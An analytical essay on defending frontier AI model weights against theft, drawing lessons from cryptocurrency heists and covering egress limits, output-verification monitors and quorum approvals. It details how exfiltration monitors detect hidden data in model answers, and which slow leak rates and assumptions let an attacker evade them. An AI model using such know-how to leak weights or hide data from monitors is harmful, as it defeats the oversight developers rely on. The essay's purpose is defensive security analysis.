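Senators had asked nine companies similar questions five months earlier. The letters, which the Office of Senator Banks (2026) published on 30 April, asked whether the companies could stop Chinese actors from stealing their models, how they dealt with insider threats, and whether they had policies for telling the government about security threats they detected. The last question suggests that legislators could not already count on hearing about every theft.

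California's frontier AI act, as passed in 2025, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but unauthorised access to weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. Outsiders therefore depend heavily on what companies choose to reveal. Similarly, The Next Web points out that when AI companies' models broke into other organisations' systems in several incidents in 2026, the companies disclosed every incident and no regulator had caught any.

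In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese AI models. One of its five main findings is that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models, and none is about stolen weight files. Investigators may have found no such theft. But they would find more distillation even if both were common, because distillers leave millions of requests in a developer's records, while weight thieves leave none after copying the files. The report also has a classified annex, where evidence of a theft would be more likely to appear.

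### What silence is worth

The less likely a theft is to become known, the less reassuring the lack of news is. The inputs in the example below are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that someone has stolen a developer's weights, and a 20 per cent chance that the public would know of such a theft by now. Out of 1,000 developers in that position, 100 would have had their weights stolen, and the public would know about 20 of those thefts. That leaves 980 developers with no news of a theft, of which 80 would have had their weights stolen. Hearing no news therefore lowers the estimated chance of a theft only from 10 per cent to about 8 per cent.

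If the chance of a theft becoming known were 99 per cent, the public would know about 99 of the 100 thefts. One unknown theft would remain among 901 silent developers, so the estimated chance that a given silent developer had suffered a theft would fall to about 0.1 per cent. The table shows the same calculation for other starting estimates, on the assumption that nobody reports a theft that did not happen.

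| Estimate before considering the silence | 20% of thefts known | 50% known | 99% known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 8% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 44% | 33% | 1% |

When few thefts become known, hearing of none gives people little reason to change their estimate of the chance that one has happened. An optimist who began at 1 per cent would still be at 0.8 per cent, and a pessimist who began at 50 per cent would still be at 44. If 99 per cent of thefts became known, both would end at 1 per cent or below.

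The chance that the public knows of a theft is the chance that the developer or somebody else notices it, multiplied by the chance that someone then discloses it. At Ronin noticing was slow and disclosure took hours, while at LuBian it was the other way round. Letters like Khanna's can improve only disclosure, because a company cannot report a theft it missed. Suppose developers notice half of all thefts and keep most of them private, so that the public knows of 20 per cent. Full and honest answers to Congress would raise that figure to 50 per cent. A reply of "none that we know of" would then lower the 10 per cent estimate to about 5, instead of the 8 that public silence alone would give.

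The longer no theft comes to light, the stronger the evidence that none happened. If 20 per cent of the remaining secret thefts came to light each year, 67 per cent would be known after five years, and five years without news would lower the 10 per cent estimate to about 3.5 per cent. By then, though, the model would be obsolete. The newest weights most need protecting, and any theft of them has had the least time to come to light.

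### Fewer losses to learn from

Custodians have learned a good deal from their losses because outsiders can investigate them. BlockSec, for example, reconstructed the Drift theft in two days, mostly from the public ledger. Analysts investigating a stolen weight file would have no such record. They would need the developer's access logs, which the developer has commercial and legal reasons to keep private and which would be incomplete if the thief had bypassed them.

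A developer can test how strongly a lack of alarms suggests that its weights haven't been stolen. It could hire people to try to copy a dummy file as large as the real weights, without warning the staff who watch for intruders, and count how often the staff notice. A small number of attempts would give an imprecise estimate. If the staff caught seven out of ten, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent. The testers would also probably be less capable than a determined state, so the test would probably overestimate how often the staff would notice the attackers who matter most. It would still give a measured detection rate, which the public record of weight theft can't provide.

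## What the size of a weight file changes

A test with a dummy file is possible only because a weight file is large enough for somebody to notice it leaving. A signing key is 32 bytes, which can be written as 64 characters or 24 ordinary words, so a thief can photograph or memorise it. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) puts frontier weights at hundreds of gigabytes or more. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights, which take up about 1.34 terabytes at two bytes each, or about 42 billion times the size of a signing key.

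Size is the difference that most clearly helps those guarding weights. If a network could send only 32 bytes a second, a thief could steal a key in one second but would need about 990 years to steal 1 TB of weights. Real limits must be far looser, because an AI service has to send answers to its customers.

### How long a copy takes to leave

With an egress limit, the cap on outgoing data, a developer can hold most traffic, such as logs and remote logins, to small amounts, but the limit has to leave room for the answers. A thief who had taken over the servers could try to use that room:

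time to copy the weights out = size of the weights ÷ (data sent per day × share the thief can use)

If servers running a 1 TB model send out 1 TB a day, a thief who could use all of that traffic could steal the weights in one day. That volume is realistic for a large service. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, said in 2024 that the company generated about 100 billion words a day, or roughly 600 GB of plain text at six characters a word.

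A day is still much longer than a theft would take without a limit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's machines had a 100-gigabit-per-second link, which can carry 1 TB in 80 seconds. The two researchers wanted to detect companies secretly training models, so they could average traffic over five minutes. An alarm based on that average would sound after the weights had gone. At Binance, staff noticed the theft after about 15 minutes, when its main phase was almost over. An egress limit therefore has to hold traffic back automatically to give staff time to react.

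The limit on outgoing data also has to cover all the servers together. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a computer with 72 accelerators running DeepSeek-R1 needs to send about 1.4 megabytes a second. At that rate, sending out a copy of the model would take 11 days. A hundred such computers, each sending a different part within its own limit, would need less than three hours.

### The case for upload limits

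Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued for limiting how much data a developer's servers can send out in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024). He asked whether a developer could serve customers for a model's whole working life while sending out less data than the weights contain. If so, even a thief who controlled every server could not get a full copy out over the network.

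Greenblatt's argument starts from a rule of thumb that developers should train a model on about 20 tokens per weight. If customers were going to use a model for vastly more tokens than that, the developer would have done better to spend more on training it. He concluded that the best model's total output in tokens would probably exceed its number of weights by a few factors of ten at most, and might be about the same. Developers build cheaper models to write far more tokens than they have weights, so his estimate doesn't apply to them.

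A developer can reduce the data that has to leave its protected data centre by not sending customers' prompts back and by keeping rejected drafts and hidden reasoning inside. It can also compress the answers with a weaker model that it would not mind losing, keeping one copy inside the data centre and another outside. When the weaker model correctly predicts the next word, the protected servers need to send almost nothing, because the outside copy can fill in the word.

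Greenblatt considered a future model with 100 TB of weights that writes a 100,000-token book for each of 8 billion people, or 800 trillion tokens in all. If the text compresses to 0.1 bits per token, the books take up 10 TB, a tenth of the model's size. At 1 bit per token they take up 100 TB, so a thief could in principle fit the whole model into the traffic. The strongest form of the plan depends on reaching 0.1 bits per token, which nobody had done. A small experiment for the article got below 1 bit, but Greenblatt thought the method was unlikely to get below 0.1 without further measures.

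He estimated a chance of about 25 per cent that upload limits could cheaply rule out theft over the network, and about 60 per cent that they would be a useful defence. He also warned that he was not a security expert and had written the article in about four hours, and that only AI companies had the usage figures needed to settle the question.

Anthropic called its egress limits "preliminary" when it announced them in May 2025. Its systems can block traffic when unusual volumes suggest a theft. Anthropic expects to lower the limits until even a thief who had broken into much of its network would have great difficulty getting the weights out before somebody noticed. Setting the limits has also forced the company to learn which data leaves its systems and why. It describes them as a step towards keeping weights on isolated networks if that becomes necessary. Anthropic has not published the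 limits, so outsiders cannot do the division above for its models. It is the only developer that Sarbakysh and Moskvin name as using egress limits to protect weights.

### Checking the answers

The one-day figure assumes that a thief could use every byte of the answers to carry weights. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025, revised March 2026) proposes a way to reduce the share of bytes a thief could use. The method relies on a model's answers being almost reproducible. A model picks each token using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed, so anyone with the weights, the prompt and the seed can work out which tokens the model should have picked.

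In their scheme, the developer logs every prompt, answer and seed. A separate, well-protected verification server takes a random sample from the log, recalculates the tokens and looks for differences. This takes less computing than generating the answers did, because the server can process a finished answer in one pass. The sample can also be small. If 1 per cent of answers had been tampered with, a sample of 460 would have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

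Some honest tokens differ too. Accelerators round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change a sum slightly, which sometimes changes which of two close candidates is chosen. At each position, Rinberg and colleagues count the tokens that the verification server would accept as honest. If it would accept only one, the position can't carry any hidden information, while two acceptable tokens allow at most one bit and eight allow at most three. Without checks, a position could carry about 16 bits. Adding up these limits across positions gives a maximum that holds for any method of hiding data, so the defender doesn't have to guess which method a thief would use.

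The tests covered four open models with roughly 3 to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check left a thief less than 0.5 per cent of the answers' capacity, which makes a theft more than 200 times slower. The table applies that share to a 1 TB model.

| Data sent out per day | All of it usable | 0.5 per cent usable |
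|---|---|---|
| 0.1 TB | 10 days | 5.5 years |
| 1 TB | 1 day | 200 days |
| 10 TB | 2.4 hours | 20 days |

Smaller models get less protection from their size. At two bytes per weight, a model with 30 billion weights fills 60 gigabytes, which an attacker could copy out in 12 days at 5 gigabytes a day. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that an attacker can shorten all of these times by compressing the weights first.

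The paper's abstract gives the rate at which the check wrongly flags honest tokens as below 10⁻², or 1 in 100, but its list of contributions gives 10⁻² per cent, or 1 in 10,000. The abstract has probably lost a per cent sign, since the results appear only as curves on a scale marked in per cent. If the errors were independent, about 99 per cent of honest 500-token answers would contain a flagged token at the higher rate and about 5 per cent at the lower, which would mean very different amounts of work for security staff.

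### Telling a leak from rounding errors

Even the lower rate is too high for a developer to raise the alarm at every flag, since 250 honest answers of 500 tokens would produce 12 or 13 false flags on average. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, ran the earlier detector on streams of 250 honest answers and raised the alarm at the first token that the detector put in its most serious category. This rule raised false alarms on 98 to 100 per cent of the honest streams, depending on the model, and missed every stream in one of the two kinds of simulated attack. The test was harsh, since Rinberg and colleagues had deliberately left developers to decide how to combine the flags.

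The replacement combines evidence from many answers into a score that starts at 1. The score rises when an answer contains a difference that rounding does not easily explain, and falls slightly when an answer contains none. The monitor raises the alarm if the score reaches 200. For honest traffic, the score does not rise on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200, however many answers the monitor checks. An equal allowance for errors in measuring how often honest answers differ brings the maximum chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1 per cent.

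In tests, the new monitor raised no false alarms on honest streams. It caught every simulated attacker who did not know the seeds, typically within 6 to 14 answers. Attackers who knew the seeds could avoid detection by leaking more slowly. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model behind the 200-fold result, the monitor caught none of those leaking at up to 0.03 bits per token within 250 answers. At that rate, leaking 1 TB of weights would take about 260 trillion tokens, which is more than five years of output at OpenAI's 2024 rate. A 32-byte key would take about 8,400 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues likewise conclude that such slow leaks may be tolerable for weights but remain a danger for small secrets.

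The 1 per cent guarantee holds only while customers' prompts, the model and its software resemble those the developer used to measure the honest rate. After a software update, the developer may therefore need to measure the rate again before staff can rely on the monitor. All the tests used models far smaller than frontier ones. Keri Warr of Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that such defences work, co-wrote both papers.

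### What the 200 days depend on

Rinberg and colleagues are explicit about their assumptions. The 200-fold slowdown holds only if:

- The verification server runs its software faithfully and does not leak the weights itself, since it needs a full copy of them.
- The log contains every outgoing message with its prompt and seed, and nobody can change it afterwards.
- No message leaves the data centre unless it answers a request.
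- Attackers cannot predict or influence which answers the server will check.
- Attackers cannot choose the random numbers.
- Attackers have no other way to send signals out, such as the timing of messages, and cannot get at the hardware.

The paper's main text allows outside attackers to choose the random seeds, but an appendix rules this out because the protection would weaken sharply. A developer should plan for the stricter condition in the appendix and not let customers set their own seeds.

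The scheme also covers only text that a model writes one token at a time. Many services speed up their models by having a smaller model draft the text, and depending on how they do this, the scheme may accept more tokens. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's tests, one image request every two seconds produced bursts of about 700 kilobytes a second, while text requests at the same rate produced far less traffic. A developer that offers images or video needs a higher egress limit, and a token check for text would not cover the extra traffic.

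### Routes around the limit

A 1 TB drive fits in a pocket, and anyone who can carry one out of the building avoids the network. Redwood Research's plan for a high-security data centre therefore includes a single entrance, searches of everyone who leaves, and maintenance teams of five who watch one another. These measures are expensive, but an attacker who has to get a person into the building runs more risk than one who can work from another country.

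Backups are a less obvious weakness. Because the weights in a backup are encrypted, a developer may guard it less closely than the servers that run the model. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a thief who copies an encrypted backup then needs only a small key from the main systems. That leaves the developer guarding a 32-byte key, as a cryptocurrency custodian does, and an egress limit can't stop the theft of something that small. The quorum over the key-encryption key has to protect the backup instead. The developer should also count transfers of encrypted copies against its egress limit, as if they were unencrypted.

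Training clusters move so much data internally that one more copy of the weights would be hard to notice. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's tests, training sent about 1 gigabyte a second between two machines, roughly 100,000 times as much as running a model. Since a training cluster serves no customers, its connection to the outside world can be much narrower, but only if the whole training run stays in one place, because separate sites have to exchange updates to the weights. A method called DiLoCo, in which groups of machines train separately and synchronise only occasionally, cut the traffic in the tests from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, still about six times the size of the model being trained. Engineers also save copies of a model during training, and a badly configured job can leave them where too many people can read them.

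The same problem arises inside a data centre that serves customers. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest limiting traffic between machines to 1 megabyte a second. Loading DeepSeek-R1 at that rate would take over 15 days, so operators have to exempt loading from the limit. In the earlier example, servers load weights 143 times a day, so one extra copy would add only 0.7 per cent to that traffic. Traffic volume is therefore a poor warning sign between the storage system and the servers, though it is useful at the outer boundary, which full copies rarely cross.

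A partner that hosts the model has its own outer boundary. Anthropic says the controls it requires of partners include role-based access, audit logs and penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break in. The published list does not include egress limits, although it may be incomplete. A cloud company's connections also carry other customers' data, so a cap on the whole site would be far too loose, and the limit has to apply to the servers that hold the weights.

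An attacker might also leave the weights where they are and run the model without monitoring on the developer's own accelerators. Redwood Research considers this much less harmful than a full theft and thinks the developer would probably discover it eventually. The unauthorized use would stop when the developer regained control of its servers.

### Transfers and limits that need a quorum

People cannot approve each of a model's answers, but full copies of the weights cross the outer boundary rarely enough for a quorum to review every transfer. A developer that sends a new version to five data centres every two weeks makes about 11 such transfers a month. The approvers also have a check that Bybit's officers lacked, because a meter on the cable measures how much data left, whatever was written in the request.

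Suppose the quorum approves sending up to 1.1 TB to one named data centre within six hours. The transfer would need about 51 megabytes a second, more than four times the average rate of a service that sends out 1 TB a day, so it needs a temporary exception to the limit. If the meter shows 2 TB, or traffic to any other address, the network can cut the connection without waiting for anyone to judge the request. The exception should expire automatically after six hours. Redwood Research recommends several separate meters, some built from unusual hardware, so that one hidden flaw cannot disable them all.

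The quorum also has to control the limits. Raising the cap, exempting a destination, changing the software on the meters or switching off the verification server can each help a thief as much as an approved transfer. In the table, raising the daily volume from 1 TB to 10 TB cuts the time for a theft from 200 days to 20, even though the check on answers still works. Drift's attacker could lift the withdrawal limits with the role they had already taken, so the people who approve access to weights should not be able to raise the egress limits on their own. One person on duty should be able to lower a limit or cut a connection at once, since a mistake there only interrupts the service.

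A developer can go further and install outgoing cables that physically cannot carry more than the service needs. An attacker who took over every administrator's account would still have to send someone to the building to replace the cables before data could leave any faster.

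## What can be undone after a theft

Egress limits and alarms help only until a complete, readable copy of the weights has left. Custodians can still freeze or recover stolen cryptocurrency, but less of it than people usually assume. Almost 18 months after its loss, Bybit had frozen or recovered only about 5 per cent of the money. Developers can do slightly more about stolen weights than people usually assume, because they can still make some kinds of stolen copy useless.

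### How custodians respond

After a theft, a custodian tries to save the remaining money by making sure the stolen key no longer controls it. An ordinary account's key can't be changed, so the owner has to create a new account and send the money there, as LuBian apparently did three days after its loss. A multisig wallet can keep its address and replace the stolen key on its list of authorized keys, provided enough honest officers remain to approve the change.

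Whether anyone can freeze stolen cryptocurrency depends on the type of token. Companies such as Tether and Circle issue stablecoins, which they promise to exchange for a dollar each. These issuers can block an address so that the coins there cannot move. Bitcoin and ether have no issuer that could do this.

About half of what Binance lost in October 2026 was in stablecoins. Financial Express' *Binance hack* reports that, among the issuers, Tether froze nearly $1.57 billion, Circle more than $800 million and Ripple around $200 million. Binance put the total frozen at about $3 billion and TRM Labs at about $2.7 billion. But about $2.4 billion was in bitcoin and ether and out of reach, according to The Straits Times' *Gone in 20 minutes, how the biggest heist in crypto history unfolded* (2026). Patrick Tan, general counsel of the blockchain intelligence firm ChainArgos, said nobody can stop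 those coins unless the thieves send them to an exchange willing and able to freeze them, or the police obtain the thieves' keys.

Binance still has to get the frozen money back. On 12 November the US Justice Department announced that it had court approval to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion of it. Four days later, Stone wrote that nobody had received anything (*Binance Hack Money*, 2026). On 18 November a court in Abu Dhabi granted a Binance company a worldwide freezing order against the unidentified hackers, and on 23 November the Justice Department sued in Washington for forfeiture of more than $1.1 billion in Circle's coin. VOA's *Abu Dhabi court gives US orders priority* found that about $825 million appears in both cases. If the American and Abu Dhabi orders conflict, the American ones take priority. The Abu Dhabi court has not decided who owns the money.

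### KelpDAO and the Arbitrum freeze

The people who govern a network can sometimes take back stolen currency that has no issuer, as they did after the theft from KelpDAO in April 2026.

KelpDAO issues rsETH, a token that represents ether its customers have locked up to earn rewards. Copies of rsETH circulate on several blockchains. As with Ronin, a bridge on Ethereum holds the originals and releases them when holders destroy the same number of copies elsewhere. The bridge can't read other blockchains, so it relies on verifiers, machines that confirm what happened there. KelpDAO's bridge used software from the company LayerZero and required confirmation from only one verifier.

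HeadTopics' *Aave ปรับเกณฑ์รับสินทรัพย์ครั้งใหญ่หลังแฮก rsETH ผ่านช่องโหว่ LayerZero*, an article in Thai, describes how attackers corrupted the data that reached a verifier on 18 April. The verifier wrongly confirmed that someone had destroyed 116,500 rsETH on a network called Unichain, and the attackers obtained that amount, worth about $292 million.

Requiring more verifiers to agree would have helped only if they had read the ledger through separate servers. Kelp now requires four verifiers. LayerZero had criticised Kelp for using one, and Kelp replied that this was LayerZero's default setting, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026).

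The attackers deposited 89,567 of the tokens as collateral with Aave, a lending service, and borrowed more than 82,650 ether. They had exchanged a token that depended on one project for a currency that no issuer can block. Aave suspended rsETH lending within an hour, by 17:52 UTC, but the attackers already had the ether.

The attackers left 30,766 ether at an address on Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions cheaply and relies on Ethereum for security. Arbitrum has a twelve-member Security Council, and any nine members acting together can change the network's core programs immediately. Traders Union's *Arbitrum locks more than 30,000 ETH stolen from Kelp DAO* (2026) reports that nine members approved a freeze.

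The council did not have the thief's signing key. Its statement, *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), explains that it temporarily changed the inbox, a program on Ethereum that passes messages to Arbitrum. The new version could send a message in the name of any address. The council used it to order a transfer from the thief's address to a holding address, then restored the original program. It combined these steps so that all of them would happen or none would, and nobody else could use the altered program in between.

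The council transferred the ether nearly 58 hours after Aave suspended lending, and it succeeded because the thieves had left the ether where it was. The transfer took place late on 20 April, New York time. The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* gives 11:26 p.m., and a post in Aave's forum thread *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* gives 03:35 UTC on 21 April, which is 11:35 p.m. on 20 April in New York. The council's own statement gives 11:26 p.m. on 21 April, which is a day late, because The Block had already reported the transfer at 12:26 a.m. that day.

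The freeze covered about $71 million, or 24 per cent of the loss. Only a vote by Arbitrum's token holders could release the money. On 8 May, The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026) reported that 90.96 per cent had voted to give it to a relief fund for the theft's victims. But a New York court had restricted the transfer on 1 May at the request of lawyers for families who hold $877 million in unpaid terrorism judgments against North Korea. The lawyers claimed the ether because investigators suspected North Korean hackers of the theft.

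COINTURK's *Arbitrum DAO, mahkeme kararıyla 71 milyon dolarlık ETH'yi Aave'ye taşıyacak*, an article in Turkish, reports Aave's objections that a thief does not become the legal owner of stolen property and that the attribution to North Korea rested largely on internet rumours. Judge Margaret Garnett then allowed the ether to be moved to a wallet controlled by Aave, subject to a further binding vote, but Aave must hand it over if the families win. At the end of May, the release was still waiting on the court.

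Holders of rsETH did not have to wait for that ruling. The relief fund, DeFi United, had secured over $300 million by 30 April, according to Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key*. Between 13 and 26 May, five deposits returned about 116,132 rsETH to the bridge, almost exactly the missing amount.

Some users welcomed the result but objected to the method. Replying to the council's statement, Robby Greenfield pointed out that the council had shown it could impersonate any address, and that nothing limits this ability to recovering stolen money. Others asked the council to publish rules for when it may act. The council used its emergency powers again after the Binance theft, to recover about $30 million, according to Brooks's *Arbitrum’s $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks* (2026). In December, a vote on giving Binance 8,426 ether and 74.6 million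 of Arbitrum's own tokens reached the required turnout, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026).

### How much custodians got back

| Theft | Taken | Frozen or recovered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binance, October 2026 | $6.3bn | $2.7bn to $3.0bn frozen | 43–48% |
| KelpDAO, April 2026 | $292m | $71m frozen | 24% |
| Bybit, February 2025 | $1.5bn | $48.4m recovered, $30.5m frozen | 5% |

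The Bybit figures come from its press release of 8 August (Bybit, 2026). The company has an interest in reporting a high number, so 5 per cent is unlikely to be too low. Most of what it lost was ether, which explains much of the difference from Binance.

Most of the recovered money seems to have come back almost at once. The day after the theft, The Block's *Bybit offers 10% bounty to anyone who assists in recovering funds* (2025) reported that the team behind one of the stolen tokens had recovered $43.5 million. If Bybit's total includes this, then investigators, courts and a 10 per cent bounty recovered only about $5 million more in the next 17 months.

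Tracing the money stolen from Bybit did little to recover it. In April 2025 Bybit's chief executive said that investigators could still follow 68.6 per cent of the funds and had lost track of 27.6 per cent, according to Yellow's *Lazarus Group Hack*. Later, The Defiant's *Over 60% of Assets Stolen in Bybit’s $1.5 Billion Hack* reported that more than $868 million could no longer be traced. Bybit has since sued North Korea and obtained an injunction against unidentified people who hold or move the money.

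### A copy cannot be given back

The thief lost the ether when the Arbitrum council moved it, because the ledger can show a coin in only one account at a time. No ledger determines who has a file. If the police seized a drive with the stolen weights and returned it, the developer would gain nothing, since it would still have its own copy, and it could not know whether the thief had made others. Changing the encryption key would not help either, because the thief could open a plaintext copy without a key.

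Donors were able to repair the KelpDAO bridge by replacing the stolen rsETH because the tokens are interchangeable. Binance could likewise promise to cover its customers' losses from its own funds. But a developer whose weights are stolen loses control over who uses the model. A payment might compensate its shareholders but would not restore that control.

A thief with the weights can privately test millions of prompts until some get past the model's refusals, then use those prompts against the developer's public service. The developer can stop this by moving its customers to a different model, much as a custodian moves funds to a new key. The replacement should not be a lightly retrained version of the stolen model, because the same prompts might work on it. The thief's own copy would keep working whatever the developer did.

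### Copies that are still encrypted

A thief who copies an encrypted backup and the locked data key stored next to it cannot use the backup without the key-encryption key. If the developer notices the theft before the thief gets that key, the developer can destroy the key and make the stolen copy useless.

If a thief has copied the encrypted weights but not the key-encryption key, the developer first has to make sure it can still open its own copy. It decrypts that copy, encrypts it again with a new data key, and locks the new data key with a new key-encryption key. At 1 gigabyte a second, this takes about 17 minutes per copy. The developer then destroys the old key-encryption key everywhere, including in backups, because a thief who stole it later could open the stolen file.

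A quorum makes it harder to be sure that a key is gone. Any two shares of a 2-of-3 quorum can rebuild the key, so the developer has to destroy at least two. For a t-of-n quorum, it has to destroy n − t + 1 shares, which is three for a 3-of-5 quorum. If the thief already has one share of the 2-of-3 quorum, the developer has to destroy both of the others. In an emergency, the developer therefore also has to find and destroy shares that protect it against loss, and one forgotten backup of a share could leave the key recoverable.

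When a thief has taken fewer shares than the threshold, the developer doesn't need to destroy the key. The key's holders can replace all their shares, as custodians do, as long as they also delete the old ones, which could still be combined with the stolen shares. The developer can then recover completely from the theft without touching the weights.

Part of a plaintext weight file isn't protected the way a share is, because each layer contains real weights that the thief can study or reuse. Researchers led by Andrey Gromov showed in 2024 that they could remove up to about half the layers from some open models with little effect on question-answering tests. They chose which layers to remove, whereas a thief whose copying was interrupted would have whatever had been copied by then. An interrupted theft is therefore much better for the developer than a complete one, but it isn't necessarily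 harmless.

The thief can also keep an encrypted file and wait. If the developer locked the data key with a method like the one in the toy example, a large enough quantum computer could work out the private key from the public one, even after every share was gone. Methods designed to resist such computers remove most of this risk, and the model might be too old to matter by the time someone builds one.

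### Computing power as a brake

Holding a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 would take ten accelerators with 141 gigabytes of memory each. If each cost $3 an hour to rent, ten would cost $30 an hour, or about $263,000 for a year of continuous use. A criminal organisation could afford that, so the need for computing power wouldn't stop it from using the model.

Restricting access to accelerators would limit how much the thief could do with a stolen model. If each copy needs ten accelerators, running 10,000 copies would take 100,000, which few organisations own and no one could rent unnoticed. Export controls and checks on cloud customers could therefore slow a state that wanted to give the model to millions of users or run huge numbers of copies. They would do much less against someone who needed a few thousand good answers.

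Chip makers could in principle build accelerators that run a model only with a valid licence. This would stop a thief only if the thief's accelerators had the restriction, and those already sold don't. Whoever issued the licences would also have power over other people's computers, comparable to the power that worried Arbitrum's users. For now, the developer's best hardware protection is to ensure that the weights leave its control only in encrypted form.

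### Recognising a stolen model

A developer can train a model to give unusual answers to a few secret prompts. The developer can then send those prompts to a suspicious service and count the matches. If there are ten prompts, and an unrelated model has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of giving each planted answer, it would match at least five only about once in 4 trillion tests.

This fingerprint can help distinguish stolen weights from a distilled model, which probably would not have learned the planted answers unless the distiller happened to ask the secret questions.

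A thief can weaken a fingerprint by training the model further, or filter out strange answers before customers see them. Revealing a secret prompt as proof also uses it up. Above all, the test requires access to the model, which a thief who uses it privately never provides. Fingerprints are most useful against companies that sell stolen models, and these are also the easiest thieves to take to court.

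### What a court can order

Courts can order a company to delete a model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete face-recognition algorithms it had developed with users' photos. A court could make a similar order against a company that was running stolen weights, and could punish its managers if they kept a copy.

A court order against a company holding stolen model weights would depend on that company's obedience, while a freezing order in cryptocurrency often doesn't need the thief's cooperation. For example, a court can order Circle to block stolen USDC, and Circle can do so whatever the thief wants. No company can disable every copy of a weights file, so a court would have to reach each holder, and a foreign intelligence agency would ignore the order.

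Public leaks are nearly as difficult to undo. In March 2023 Meta had the code-hosting site GitHub remove a tool for downloading its leaked LLaMA weights, but other people had already copied the files. After Miqu appeared on Hugging Face, Mistral's chief executive responded when a takedown could no longer have undone the leak. He did not publicly demand one, and jokingly suggested that the uploader consider crediting the company.

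### How quickly a stolen model loses value

A stolen model gives its thief less of an advantage as rivals release better ones. Suppose this advantage halves every six months. After 19 months, the time Google took to discover Linwei Ding's uploads, the thief would have had about 89 per cent of the total benefit, so even a perfect remedy at that point would help the developer little.

A stolen model loses value in commercial and military competition as better models appear, because its value there depends on what others have. The danger of misuse declines less. If a model can help someone build a biological weapon, it can still do so after a better model appears. That danger falls only if other people develop defences, or if an equally dangerous model becomes freely available, so that the theft no longer adds much. A developer therefore can't assume that an old model is safe to lose.

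The thief may also keep some of the benefit after the model is obsolete. They can use its answers to train a successor, or study the weights to learn how the developer built it.

### Preventing a theft or recovering from one

The expected loss from a theft is the chance that it happens, multiplied by the value at risk and by the share that nobody recovers. A custodian with $1 billion and a 10 per cent chance of losing all of it in a year would have an expected loss of $95 million if it could recover 5 per cent, as Bybit has, and $52 million if it could recover 48 per cent, the top of the range for Binance. To reach $52 million by prevention alone, it would have to cut the chance of theft from 10 per cent to about 5.5. Close contacts with issuers and a preference for tokens that issuers can block could therefore be worth almost as much as halving the risk. This counts frozen money as recovered,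 which is generous while the courts are still deciding who owns it.

A developer can recover almost nothing after a theft of readable weights, however quickly it reacts, so it should devote far more of its effort to prevention than a cryptocurrency custodian needs to.

A developer can also arrange its systems so that more thefts can be undone. Suppose half of all successful thieves got only an encrypted copy, and the developer destroyed the key in time in 80 per cent of those cases. The developer would avoid 40 per cent of the losses, the same benefit as cutting the chance of theft from 10 per cent to 6. This would require it to keep few readable copies, know where every backup of every key share is, and practise destroying a key before a theft occurs.

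Practice matters because the remedy, destroying a key, can also destroy the developer's own model. An attacker who can fake an alarm might persuade staff to delete the only key to the weights, and no one could undo that either. Destroying a key should therefore require approval from a quorum that has first confirmed that a newly encrypted copy of the weights can be decrypted.

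## Which custody lessons apply to a quorum over weights

Besides destroying a key, a developer might leave other decisions to a quorum, such as sending a copy of the weights to another site, giving a researcher access to them, or changing who belongs to the quorum. Thieves have beaten custodians' quorums in several ways, and each is a lesson for a developer only if the same mechanism exists where the weights are kept. Five lessons apply with some changes, the practice of delaying large transfers applies in part, and two of the habits custodians rely on most barely apply.

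### Seeing what an approval will do

The signers at Bybit and Drift approved something other than what they intended. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* lists two similar thefts, $230 million from the exchange WazirX and $50 million from the lending service Radiant Capital, in which attackers targeted people and procedures instead of flaws in code. An AI developer whose staff approve requests on a web page has the same weakness.

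Trail of Bits advises custodians to recheck each transaction with a script on a separate, secure computer and compare the result with what the signing device shows, character by character. The firm reconstructed parts of its account of Bybit from outside and warns that some details may be wrong, but the advice doesn't depend on them. For weights, the second computer has to show the destination, the software that will handle the weights there, and how long the permission lasts. It doesn't need to show an amount, as it would for a payment, because releasing even one copy can expose the weights completely.

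The destination is the easiest of these to control. Trail of Bits suggests limiting where a wallet can send money. A developer can likewise keep a short list of sites that may receive weights and have the key service refuse all others. An attacker who falsified the approval page could then misdirect a copy only to another of the developer's own sites. The quorum would have to approve any addition to the list separately.

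The software is harder to check, because approvers see only a 64-character hash. If they compare just the first four and last four characters, an attacker can keep making small changes to a malicious program until those eight match. There are about 4.3 billion possible combinations, which one graphics processor can try in a few seconds. Thieves already use look-alike account addresses to steal cryptocurrency. No computer could make enough attempts to match all 64 characters, so a machine should compare the full hash. The approvers can then judge what people can read: what has changed since the last approved version, who reviewed each change, and whether the program can now open connections or write files that it couldn't before.

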